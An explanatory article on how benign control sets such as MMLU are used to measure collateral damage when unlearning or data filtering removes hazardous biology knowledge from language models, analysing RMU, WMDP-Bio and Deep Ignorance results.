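# Retain sets and matched benign controls in tests of hazardous biology knowledge in AI models

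## What a benign control is for when dangerous biology knowledge is tested

Large language models learn biology from the text they train on, and a small part of that biology could help someone make a weapon. Developers try to remove that part from a model, or to find out whether the model has it. For both purposes, they usually use multiple-choice questions on dangerous or nearly dangerous topics. The share that the model answers correctly is its hazard score. Most of these tests offer four choices, so a model that guesses will score about 25%, the chance level. A drop towards 25% after a developer tries to remove the dangerous knowledge does not by itself show that the knowledge is gone.

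The same drop has at least two other explanations. The treatment may have erased the model's knowledge of biology in general, or damaged the model so badly that it can no longer follow a question on any subject. A benign control is a set of harmless questions that researchers score alongside the hazard questions to tell these cases apart. They call the loss of harmless knowledge collateral damage, and they say a removal has high specificity if it affects its target and little else.

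Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried four methods of removing hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Their hazard score was accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 biology questions they wrote for the purpose. Their main control was MMLU, a test of 57 school, university and professional subjects. The untreated model scored 63.7% on WMDP-Bio and 58.1% on MMLU. One of the methods, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), weakens the parameters that matter more for dangerous text than for harmless text. It lowered the hazard score to 50.2%, but it lowered the MMLU score by more, to 40.7%, so it damaged the knowledge the researchers wanted to keep more than the knowledge they wanted to remove. Without the MMLU result, SSD would have looked like a partial success.

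Each of the two scores can fall or hold steady, so there are four possible outcomes. The examples below come from the same experiments. Li and colleagues devised RMU, and LLMU is an earlier method.

| Hazard score | Control score | What the pair suggests | Zephyr-7B example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Holds | The removal was specific, as far as this control can detect | RMU: hazard 63.7% to 31.2%, MMLU 58.1% to 57.1% |
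| Falls | Falls | Harmless knowledge went too, or the whole model broke | SSD: hazard 63.7% to 50.2%, MMLU 58.1% to 40.7% |
| Holds | Falls | The treatment did damage and removed little | LLMU: hazard 63.7% to 59.5%, MMLU 58.1% to 44.7% |
| Holds | Holds | The treatment had little effect | The untreated model |

Results do not always fit into one row. Another method, SCRUB, lowered the hazard score to 43.8% and MMLU to 51.2%, a substantial removal of hazardous knowledge with a moderate loss of general knowledge. But the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by GPT-4, fell from 7.33 to 1.43. The model could barely hold a conversation, and a multiple-choice control would have missed most of that damage.

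The row a model belongs in also depends on which control fills the second column. Li and colleagues found that RMU left the overall MMLU score almost unchanged, while the score on the virology part dropped sharply. The model therefore belongs in the top row if the control is all of MMLU, but in the row below if the control is virology alone. *PreUnlearn* (2026), which tries to predict collateral damage before a removal is run, divides the effects into three layers: the intended loss, damage within the same domain, and damage in unrelated domains. It also argues that existing evaluations are too coarse to describe the damage properly.

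A benign control is useful even when no one has removed hazardous knowledge from the model. If a new model scores low on hazard questions, a control helps the developer tell whether it lacks weapons knowledge specifically or is poor at biology in general. If it is poor at biology in general, the low score is no reassurance about later models that are better at it.

### Unlearning, data filtering and refusal training

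Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. The developer first assembles a forget set, the texts or questions that represent the knowledge to be removed. Many methods then adjust the model's parameters to make a sum of two penalties as small as possible:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss stays high for as long as the model processes the dangerous text in its normal way. The retain loss rises as the model's handling of harmless text drifts away from the original. The weight α sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. If α is too low, the method removes harmless knowledge along with the target, and if it is too high, the method leaves much of the target in place. Some loss of harmless knowledge is almost inevitable, so tests need to measure how large it is.

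Data filtering acts earlier, when developers remove the chosen documents from the training text so that the model never learns from them. Because there is no "before" score, developers have to compare the model with a second one that they trained in the same way on unfiltered text.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests without removing the underlying knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark*, a web page from the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that led the work on the test, contrasts existing safeguards, which teach a model to suppress hazardous knowledge, with unlearning, which is meant to remove it. With refusal training, the benign control has a different purpose, which is to check whether the model refuses harmless questions it could answer.

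An ordinary multiple-choice test counts both refusals and wrong answers as misses, so a model that refuses can get the same score as one that lacks the knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which compares unlearning methods with refusal training, counts refusals separately for this reason. It measures refusal selectivity as one minus the ratio of the refusal rate on benign questions to the refusal rate on hazardous ones. The score is 1 if a model refuses only hazardous questions and 0 if it refuses both kinds at the same rate. A model that refused 80% of the hazardous questions and 20% of the benign ones would score 0.75.

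### Two meanings of "retain set"

Papers on unlearning use "retain set" for two things. A retain training set is the harmless text used to compute the retain loss in the formula above while the method changes the model. A retain test is the set of harmless questions that researchers score before and after unlearning.

Li and colleagues' retain set did not match their benign control. They used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to preserve the model's other abilities during unlearning, and MMLU questions to measure how well those abilities were preserved. Their biology forget set consisted of PubMed papers that the question writers had drawn on for WMDP-Bio. They also built a biology retain set by sampling papers from across general biology and excluding any that were in the forget set or contained keywords for the hazardous topics. They released this set for others to try but did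 not use it themselves, because RMU worked better when the retain text was quite unlike the forget text. Similar text apparently retaught the model what it had just lost.

Pairing Wikitext with MMLU has become a habit, and the pair isn't particular to biology. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses Wikitext as retain data and MMLU as the retain test for dangerous knowledge, and it uses the same pair in a separate experiment on toxic language. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also uses Wikitext as its retain text, yet two of the methods it compares still cut MMLU accuracy substantially as they brought hazard scores close to guessing. Using retain text in an experiment is therefore no evidence that harmless knowledge survived, and researchers have to test for that.

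The opposite risk is that the two retain sets resemble each other too closely. The method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) runs benign questions from the same domain as the hazard through the model and uses the model's internal activations to map the region that the removal should leave alone. This is a sensible way to protect benign science, but if the retain test used much the same questions, a good score would mainly show that the method had protected the material its designers chose. It would be weaker evidence about neighbouring biology they had not thought to include.

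### How WMDP-Bio came about

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI convened a consortium of academics and technical consultants in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, who wrote the questions. The first release had 4,157 questions across the three fields, and people still cite that figure. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668, of which 1,273 are on biology. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the copy in the UK government's public library of AI tests, also has 3,668.

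Before 2024, the serious tests of hazardous biology were private, so outside researchers could not use them to develop or compare safeguards. A public test of real weapons knowledge would have helped attackers. As a compromise, Li and colleagues wrote hazard proxies, which are questions close to dangerous knowledge that experts judged safe to publish. They say each one covers a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the knowledge that worries them.

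They divide biology into three levels:

- General biology, of the kind in a school textbook, which a model should keep.
- Expert-level knowledge that could lead towards a weapon, such as advanced virology. WMDP-Bio tests this level, and unlearning aims to remove it.
- Knowledge of how to make and use a biological weapon, which the test leaves out. The hope is that a model without the middle level will be unable to supply this one either.

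The questions follow the steps from planning an attack to designing, building and testing an agent, and fall into six categories. Two of these, bioweapons and bioterrorism (which is largely historical) and reverse genetics, contain 449 questions. The other 824 questions cover viral vectors, dual-use virology, research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, and ways access to biological threats could widen. The question writers favoured knowledge whose main use is offensive and avoided defensive topics such as biosafety procedures, because a model that lost that knowledge would be less useful to people who prevent outbreaks. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more then judged whether each biology and chemistry question was too sensitive to publish, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against US export controls.

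The reviewers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and Li and colleagues kept these as a private test of whether the proxy works. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after RMU. This is good evidence that the public set tracks somewhat more dangerous facts, but weaker evidence about weapons. The private questions came from the same writing process and had the same format, and the comparison covers only one small model.

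Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what an attacker would need. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a 2025 article from a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes WMDP as a textbook-like test of generally hazardous knowledge. It rates a rival test of practical virology skill as much more informative. It also says that a poor score on tests of this kind is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good score is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them. Low scores are therefore the most informative, but a broken model also produces them.

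### MMLU and its biology

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is an older benchmark that Dan Hendrycks, also a senior author of the WMDP paper, released with colleagues in 2020 to measure how much language models knew. It was not designed for safety work. Its 15,908 questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law. The life-science subjects include high-school biology, college biology, anatomy, medical genetics and virology. Li and colleagues single out college biology and virology as the closest to their biosecurity questions.

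MMLU is a convenient control because its questions have four choices, like those in WMDP, so the same software can run both tests and read the answers in the same way. But the strongest models were already answering about 88% of it correctly by mid-2024, which leaves little room to distinguish a very good model from an excellent one. Reviewers who rechecked a large sample by hand that year also marked 57% of the virology questions as faulty, with wrong answer keys the most common problem. These faults matter for a control because virology is the part of MMLU closest to the hazardous material.

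### What a control could match

The bottom one of WMDP's three levels of knowledge is harmless and mostly easy, while the middle one is hazardous and mostly hard, so a comparison between them varies both hazard and difficulty. If a treatment mainly destroys difficult, specialised knowledge of every kind, the hazard score will fall and the textbook score will hold, and the result will look as if the treatment removed only hazardous knowledge. To rule that out, researchers need matched benign controls, which are harmless questions that resemble the hazardous ones in other respects, such as difficulty.

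A control can match the hazardous material in several ways, most obviously in subject. *Mark, Don't Erase* arranges parts of MMLU by their distance from the hazard, with virology as the adjacent domain and general biology and non-scientific subjects further out. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse the right biology requests, labels some harmless prompts as close to the boundary. These cover conceptual virology, pathogen evolution, biosafety policy and the gene-synthesis industry, with six prompts on each. Other harmless prompts, on topics such as the genetics of inheritance or microbes that cause no disease, are further from it.

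Difficulty has to be matched separately from subject, because a control can share a subject with the hazard and still be far easier. Format matters because a treatment can damage a model's ability to handle one kind of question without changing what it knows. If the hazard questions have four answer choices and the control asks for an essay, nobody can tell whether the treatment changed the model's knowledge or its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

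How often a fact appears in the training text gets less attention. Li and colleagues warn that memorised facts may be over-represented in WMDP-Bio, since many of the questions came from open-access papers that the models were probably trained on. A fact that appears in a few papers may well be easier to remove than one that appears in every textbook. If so, a model would retain a control made of textbook facts because they are common, rather than because they are harmless.

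These properties are hard to satisfy together. The closer a control is to the hazard in subject and difficulty, the more likely an expert reviewer is to judge it hazardous. Researchers disagree about which controls are enough. Some accept a broad test such as MMLU because it will show whether the treatment has badly damaged the model. Those who want to protect biology in particular report results separately for benign subjects such as college biology and virology. Others want control questions on the topics closest to the hazard, where they expect the most collateral damage. Still others doubt that any control is enough, because they think hazardous and ordinary biology rest on the same knowledge, so a model cannot lose one without losing some of the other.

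## The case for a broad knowledge test as the control

Most people who use a chatbot never ask it about virology. They want it to follow instructions, write clearly and answer questions on hundreds of subjects, and a model that has lost those abilities is useless to them however safe it is. A control for these users has to show that the model is still generally capable, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, does that better than a narrow biology test could. Li and colleagues defined the task as lowering a model's accuracy on WMDP while maintaining its scores on general tests such as MMLU and MT-Bench.

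A broad test also reveals the worst failures. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) compares a new method with five existing ones. All five lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 63.6% to between 24% and 26%, which on its own looks like complete removal. But they also lowered MMLU from 57.7% to between 23% and 28%, so the models were close to guessing on every subject. The new method lowered WMDP-Bio to 27.3% and kept MMLU at 56.5%. One of the five was RMU, which did far better in Li and colleagues' own experiments, so its failure here may be due more to the settings than to the method. Adj-MMLU, a narrower score in the same table that apparently covers the subjects nearest each hazard, leads to the same conclusion as MMLU. For biology it started at 64.9%, fell to between 23% and 33% under the five existing methods, and dropped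 only to 63.9% under the new one.

MMLU also has practical advantages. *KUDA* (2026), which proposes another unlearning method, cites MMLU's wide range of subjects, its spread of difficulty from elementary to advanced, and its multiple-choice format, which matches WMDP's. Anyone can run the test, so readers can compare results from different laboratories. Because the questions already exist, the designers of a new method can't pick a set that favors it.

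Some people do need virology. Supporters of the broad control can answer that the developer should give approved researchers the unmodified model, so the public version only has to be good at everything else. How well this answer works depends on how much virology the public version loses, and the best evidence on that comes from the original RMU experiments.

### How RMU works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, which is a word or part of a word, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU disrupts these activations when the text resembles the hazardous papers and tries to leave them alone otherwise. It works as follows:

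1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model for reference, and choose a layer, ℓ, at which to measure activations.
2. Draw a random direction, u, and keep it fixed throughout.
3. Run hazardous text through the model that is being changed. Measure how far its activations at layer ℓ are from a target, c·u, where the number c sets the size of the target.
4. Run harmless text through both models, and measure how far apart their activations are at layer ℓ.
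5. Combine the two measurements into a total loss, and adjust the weights in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ to make it smaller.
6. Repeat with new batches of text, alternating between biology and cybersecurity if the aim is to remove both.

If h(t) stands for the activations at layer ℓ on token t, the losses are:

forget loss = average of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖² over harmless text

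The double bars mean the length of the difference between two lists of numbers, so each loss is an average squared distance. The forget loss pulls every hazardous passage towards the same meaningless point, and the retain loss pulls harmless passages back to where the original model put them. RMU multiplies the retain loss by the weight α and adds the result to the forget loss.

Li and colleagues searched for settings that worked on each model. They measured activations at layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and at layer 15 in Yi-34B. They set α to 1,200 for Zephyr, 1,600 for Mixtral and 350 for Yi, and c to 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for the other two. The large values of α mostly put the retain and forget losses on a comparable scale, rather than showing how much more they valued harmless knowledge. The retain loss starts at zero because the model being trained is initially identical to the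 original, while the forget loss starts well above zero.

CUT, an earlier version of RMU, steered the model's activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding of the subject. Li and colleagues later found that the direction hardly mattered. The method worked by making the activations larger, which left the later layers unable to process them. RMU therefore uses a random direction instead.

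In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) explain mathematically why this produces wrong answers. They assume that RMU has moved every hazardous token to c·u, apart from a small random error. The later layers then receive almost the same input whatever the question. The model's scores for possible next words scatter around a centre that does not depend on the question, so the model loses confidence and gives wrong or nonsensical answers. Its score on a four-choice test would then be close to chance.

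The same analysis explains why Li and colleagues did better with early layers. Activations tend to be larger in later layers, and Dang and colleagues found that the forget loss does not converge when the activations are larger than c. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, adjusts c to the size of the activations on each hazardous text, which makes the method effective at most layers.

Neither loss defines "hazardous", so the method has to generalise from one set of text to disrupt and another to preserve. Its effect on an introductory virology question therefore depends on whether the model's activations for that question are more like those for the first set or the second.

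### Why the retain text came from Wikipedia

Li and colleagues used Wikitext as their retain set instead of the general-biology papers they had collected from PubMed. The papers were more relevant to protecting ordinary biology knowledge, but Wikitext worked better, apparently because text similar to the removed material retaught it to the model.

This could happen because the two losses conflict. Papers on harmless microbiology and on dangerous viruses share much of their vocabulary and many of their methods, so the original model gives them similar activations. The forget loss pushes those activations towards c·u while the retain loss pulls nearly the same activations back, and both act on the same three layers. With a large α, the retain loss can outweigh the forget loss. Wikipedia articles on football clubs or medieval kings don't create this conflict, because their activations are far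 from those for virology papers.

Using Wikitext as the retain text strengthened the removal of knowledge but made it less clear what was protected. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, with this text, RMU offers no way to specify exactly which knowledge to keep.

Li and colleagues did use the biology corpus to check the finished model. In Yi-34B, activations on the hazardous papers grew enormously after about 200 training steps, while activations on the general-biology papers stayed close to the original model's, even though the method had never trained on them. This is encouraging evidence that using Wikipedia as the retain set can also protect much of a model's biology knowledge. But they had used keywords to keep hazardous topics out of the biology corpus, which probably excluded a lot of ordinary virology too, so the check could not detect damage in the area where it was most likely.

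### The 2024 results

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open models that were strong for their size in early 2024 but are now far behind the best models. The scores are the percentages of questions answered correctly before and after RMU.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU overall | College biology | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
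| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

On the first two columns of scores alone, RMU looks like a clear success. The hazard score fell by between 32 and 45 points, and the overall MMLU score fell by no more than two. Conversational ability also held up, with MT-Bench scores falling by 0.23 for Zephyr, 0.06 for Yi and 0.13 for Mixtral. College biology scores fell by between one and five points, which suggests that RMU can separate much of ordinary biology from the hazardous kind.

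Virology scores fell much further than college biology scores. Zephyr lost 26.5 points and Yi lost 34.9, leaving both close to the chance level of 25%, and Mixtral lost almost 16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "unlearns too much", because it removes introductory knowledge of virology and computer security, and they call for more precise methods.

The choice of control also changes which method looks best. Of the four methods tested on Zephyr, RMU left the highest overall MMLU score but the lowest score in virology, the subject closest to the hazard. Its virology score was 25.9%, compared with between 37% and 41% for the other three. That doesn't make the other three preferable, because they removed much less hazardous knowledge and did more damage elsewhere.

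### How the average hides virology

The overall MMLU score barely moves when virology collapses because virology is such a small part of the test. Of MMLU's 15,908 questions, about 14,000 are in the part that researchers score, and the rest are for practice and tuning. Virology has 166 of the 14,000. The published scores fit that count: 52.4% is 87 correct answers out of 166, and 25.9% is 43. For Zephyr, then:

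87 − 43 = 44 virology answers lost

44 ÷ 14,000 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points

Zephyr's fall of 26.5 points in virology lowers its overall score by about 0.3 points, less than a third of the small overall drop that Li and colleagues reported for it. By the same calculation, Yi gave 58 fewer correct virology answers, which lowers its overall score by 0.4 points, and Mixtral gave 26 fewer, which lowers its score by 0.2 points. Even if Zephyr had got every virology question wrong, its overall score would have fallen by only 0.6 points. Giving all 57 subjects equal weight would not help much, because Zephyr's fall in virology would then lower the average by about 0.5 points.

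Shifts of this size are easy to overlook. An MMLU score near 58% on 14,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, and changing an unlearning method's settings can easily shift the score by more than that.

Supporters of the broad control have a good argument if the aim is to measure how much an ordinary user loses. Virology makes up 1.2% of MMLU and probably an even smaller share of what people ask chatbots, so a fall of 0.3 points in the average score is about right.

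But researchers also use the same number to claim that the removal was specific. The average over 57 subjects is poor evidence for this, because collateral damage is concentrated in topics close to the target, where MMLU has few questions. An MMLU score of 57.1% is good evidence that Zephyr can still answer questions about history and law, but almost no evidence about its knowledge of virology.

Outside biology too, removals with very different side effects can produce almost the same overall MMLU score. Li and colleagues used RMU to remove three ordinary subject areas from Zephyr, each with a related MMLU subject as a nearby control. When they removed law, accuracy on the law questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, as intended, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Overall MMLU fell only from 58.6% to 54.5%, and since the law set has more than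 1,000 questions, at least half of that fall came from questions the method was supposed to affect. Removing economics did far less damage to its control, econometrics, which fell from 45.6% to 41.2%, yet overall MMLU fell nearly as much, to 55.0%.

### How papers from 2026 use MMLU

Li and colleagues published the subject scores alongside the overall score, but many later papers report only the overall score. *GROM* (2026), which presents a fast unlearning method, measures forgetting on WMDP-Bio and retained ability on the whole of MMLU. *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026), which uses a small language model to invent and refine unlearning methods, does the same. Both papers justify this choice as following the procedure of earlier work on WMDP, and both treat MMLU as a measure of broad general knowledge.

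*UnlearningSoup* (2026) and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) both describe MMLU as WMDP's retained set, as if it came with the benchmark. *UnlearningSoup* also combines the biology and cybersecurity scores into a single figure, the square root of the average of their squares, so its summary of forgetting isn't specific to biology either. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* describes its check as average MMLU accuracy with a focus on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity. This closely follows Li and colleagues' wording, but they also reported college biology and virology, while the paper's main results tables have only one MMLU column for each model.

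A practical reason for the habit is that WMDP has no harmless questions of its own. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) compared ways of filtering out hazardous requests, but they left one filter out of their WMDP experiments because it needed labelled examples of harmless questions for training.

Researchers use nearby controls when a benchmark provides them. Batorski and Swoboda also test their method on TOFU, in which a model has to forget facts about some invented authors. They report scores on other invented authors, real authors and general facts about the world, which shows how far the damage spreads. In another test, the model has to forget the Harry Potter novels while keeping what it knows from a fan encyclopedia about them. They rely on a single broad score only for hazardous biology. This suggests that researchers choose the broad score more for convenience than because they have concluded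 that nearby knowledge does not matter.

Some researchers add a second control that is even further from biology. *From Domains to Instances* (2026), which generates synthetic text for unlearning, reports scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, alongside MMLU. A mathematics test is a sensible check of whether a model can still reason through several steps, but it cannot show how the model's knowledge of virology has changed.

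The average can hide wrongful refusals as well as lost knowledge. Pan and Wang leave the model's weights unchanged and give it written rules about which requests to refuse. With these rules, Qwen3-14B refused 96.0% of WMDP-Bio questions and only 3.3% of MMLU questions. A simpler filter refused 47.0% of the WMDP-Bio questions and 28.4% of the MMLU questions, and the broad control is adequate for showing that difference. But 3.3% of MMLU's 14,000 questions is about 460, and its virology and college biology sections together have only 310. The model could have refused every question in those two sections and still got the same score. There is no evidence that it did, but wrongful refusals are to be expected on harmless questions close to the hazardous material. The system first checks whether a request resembles that material, and Pan and Wang added a second check because the first can wrongly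 stop harmless requests that are close to it.

Researchers also use MMLU to make comparisons between unlearning methods fair, since any method can lower the hazard score if it is allowed to do enough damage. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on a small model, StableLM Zephyr 3B, using a version of each that scored close to 35% on MMLU, down from 45.0% for the untreated model. Their hazard scores, measured on WMDP-Bio, ranged from 36.5% to 40.6%. But their MMLU scores still ranged from 34.3% to 36.2%, a wider gap than there would be if two models differed only on MMLU's 166 virology questions and one got them all right while the other got them all wrong. The procedure therefore matches the methods on general damage but does not control for damage to nearby biology.

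Relying on a broad score is riskier when the score helps to choose the method. Batorski and Swoboda tested 65 candidate methods in each search and ranked them by a score that gives equal weight to forgetting and retained ability. The top-ranked method for WMDP brought Llama-3-8B-Instruct down to 25% on WMDP-Bio and left it with 53% on MMLU, compared with 65% for the untreated model and 44% for the best existing method at the same level of forgetting. If overall MMLU is the measure of retained ability, as it is in their published results, then losing as much virology knowledge as Zephyr did would lower a candidate's score by about 0.15 points, while reducing the hazard score by one point would raise it by 0.5. Such a search would favour a method that lost virology knowledge in exchange for a slightly lower hazard score, even though nobody had decided that the trade was worth making.

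### Giving approved researchers the unmodified model

The case for a broad control relies on structured access to address the loss of virology knowledge. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through an interface instead of releasing the weights. Ordinary users get a version with hazardous knowledge removed, while approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, get the original under strict rules. Li and colleagues proposed this in 2024 to address the concern that removing dual-use knowledge would hurt defenders as much as attackers. They noted that OpenAI had already given selected testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards, including for experiments on biological misuse.

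The broad control is much easier to defend if the people who depend on virology don't use the public model, because that model can then lose some virology without hurting their work. Li and colleagues consider this arrangement especially important in cybersecurity, where most knowledge can serve both attack and defence. In biology, they argue, some knowledge is mainly offensive. Their example is the history of weapons programmes, which a model could lose without much harm to work on countermeasures.

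What RMU removed, though, went well beyond the history of weapons programmes. The virology questions in MMLU are introductory, and the people who need introductory virology include nursing students, schoolteachers and journalists covering an outbreak. Few of them would apply for special access, and a developer would find it hard to vet them all. Li and colleagues recognise that the scheme depends on checking who customers are and what they intend, much as banks have to. That is feasible for a few hundred research groups but much less so for everyone who wants to understand how a vaccine works. (Whether a public model ought to keep this knowledge at all is a separate dispute.)

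Structured access is also impossible once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can no longer control who uses which version. All three models in the RMU experiments had public weights. Li and colleagues say their approach is mainly for models behind an interface, and they found that further training on the forget text could restore what RMU had removed from an open model. A developer that removes hazardous knowledge from an open model before release offers only that version, so any virology the model has lost is unavailable to everyone who relies on it.

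Even when people can use the model only through an interface, the developer has to know what the public version can no longer do before deciding who needs the original. A developer who saw only Zephyr's overall score of 57.1% would have no reason to offer virologists a different model, but the virology score of 25.9% would show that they need one.

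## The case for scoring benign biology subjects separately

Removing dangerous virology from a model is most likely to damage its knowledge of harmless virology, then the rest of biology, and least likely to damage its knowledge of law or history. People who take this view want a separate retain test made up only of harmless biology. They still report a broad score to show whether the model works at all, but they count a fall in the biology score as damage even when the broad average holds steady.

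Scoring benign biology subjects separately takes almost no extra work, because anyone who runs MMLU already has a result for each of its subjects. It is harder to show that damage is concentrated around the target, and to choose benign subjects that would reveal it.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Some early evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who removed knowledge of one subject from Zephyr-7B while trying to keep knowledge of a neighbouring one. They paired law with jurisprudence (the theory of law), economics with econometrics (the statistical study of economic data), and physics with mathematics. The neighbouring subjects are not themselves dangerous, so they avoid the usual objection to controls close to hazardous biology.

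Raw falls in score are hard to compare, because a subject that starts at 71% has more to lose than one that starts at 46%. One way round this is to work out how much of the score above the 25% chance level disappeared:

share lost = (score before − score after) ÷ (score before − 25)

| Removed from Zephyr-7B | Neighbouring subject | Neighbour's score | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0 | 74% |
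| Economics | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2 | 21% |
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 11% |

In each case the neighbouring subject lost a larger share than MMLU as a whole, which lost 12% after the removal of law, 11% after economics, and 3% after hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Econometrics has only 114 questions, and its fall of five correct answers could easily be chance. The evidence from jurisprudence is stronger, because its fall from 77 correct answers to 40, out of 108, is unlikely to be chance.

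The difference between those two neighbours probably comes from the wording of the questions. Jurisprudence questions share the vocabulary of courts, statutes and rights with the rest of law, while econometrics questions are mostly statistics. RMU disturbs a model on any text that resembles the forget text, so a subject's name is only a rough guide to how much its score will fall. Biology subjects also vary widely, with college biology losing 11% of its above-chance score and virology losing 97%. A retain test labelled "biology" could therefore show heavy damage or very little, depending on which parts of biology it covers.

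### How Deep Ignorance filters biology out

Data filtering may reduce a model's knowledge of benign biology, even though it ought to do less damage than unlearning because it doesn't alter a trained model. Filters for hazardous biology also remove some harmless documents by mistake, and most of these are about other biology, so the model is trained on less of it.

The largest public test of this is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, mostly from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web pages, followed by 50 billion tokens in a final "annealing" phase with richer text, 23% of it from academic papers. The filter has two stages:

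1. A blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. A language model drew these from the papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set, and a second pass kept the terms it judged relevant to biological risk. Any document with two or more of the terms goes on to the second stage.
2. A small text classifier, ModernBERT, which estimates the probability that a passage is hazardous. The filter removes the document if any passage scores above 0.0105, or about 1%.

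O'Brien and colleagues trained the classifier using general-biology papers as examples of biology it should keep. The same papers had worked badly as retain text for RMU.

The strong filter removes every document that the blocklist flags, in both phases of training, without using the classifier. The weak filter does the same to the web pages but uses the classifier in the annealing phase, which contains most of the scientific text. It then replaces the removed text with flagged documents that the classifier has cleared, to keep the amount of science about the same.

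| Model | Web documents removed | Annealing documents removed | WMDP-Bio | All of MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | none | 52.79% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% | 41.16% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | 39.91% | 43.21% | 55.53% |

The 8.42% removed from the web collection is nearly 35 million of about 410 million documents, and few of them can have been dangerous. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazard-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazard-related. Hazardous documents made up about a third of that test set and are far rarer on the open web, so the 44% would probably be much lower there.

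O'Brien and colleagues also released a model trained with the classifier's threshold raised to 0.5, so that the filter removed a document only if it contained a passage rated more likely hazardous than not. That filter removed only 0.94% of the web documents. By the classifier's scores, about one in nine of the web documents that the weak and strong filters removed contained a passage that was probably hazardous. This model would be a good test of how much benign biology knowledge the stricter filters made models lose, but the main experiments did not include it.

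The team chose to over-filter. When they sampled the removed documents, they found many that merely discussed the social and economic effects of COVID-19. Most of the documents from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, looked like mistakes, and one removed text was about monitoring drought. The removed scientific papers were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology. They include a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease and a study of blood cells from patients with hepatitis B, both topics a medical student might well want a model to cover.

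### The two controls in Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues divided MMLU to measure that kind of loss. MMLU-No-Bio contains 53 of the 57 subjects, leaving out high-school biology, college biology, virology and medical genetics. It represents knowledge that has little to do with the filtered documents. MMLU-HSC-Bio contains only high-school and college biology, and represents relevant but harmless biology. The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of both controls because they judged that these subjects overlap too much with the topics of WMDP-Bio.

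Scoring benign biology subjects separately is a clear improvement on a single average. A drop in the MMLU-HSC-Bio score could not be excused as intended, since nobody proposes to remove school biology, and averaging with the other 53 subjects could not hide it.

Despite its name, MMLU-No-Bio still includes some biology-related subjects, with about 1,150 questions on anatomy, clinical knowledge, nutrition, and college and professional medicine. Because the filters removed many biomedical papers, some of the unintended loss of benign knowledge could appear in the control that is meant to be far from biology.

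O'Brien and colleagues show the scores on the two controls in a bar chart that covers the unfiltered model, the two filtered models, and two versions of the unfiltered model treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text. They describe the effects of filtering and circuit breaking on general abilities as similarly minor. But their detailed table of filtering results has a single column for the whole of MMLU, so readers have to estimate from the chart how many points each filter took off the benign biology score.

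### What "no observed degradation" covers

The abstract of *Deep Ignorance* reports "no observed degradation to unrelated capabilities", and the results section refers to "no apparent net degradation of non-bio capabilities". Taken literally, neither phrase covers benign biology. The omission matters more in the revised version, published at the ICLR conference, because O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) say there that they aimed to preserve scientific knowledge as well as performance on general language tasks. Their claim about the results still covers only abilities outside biology.

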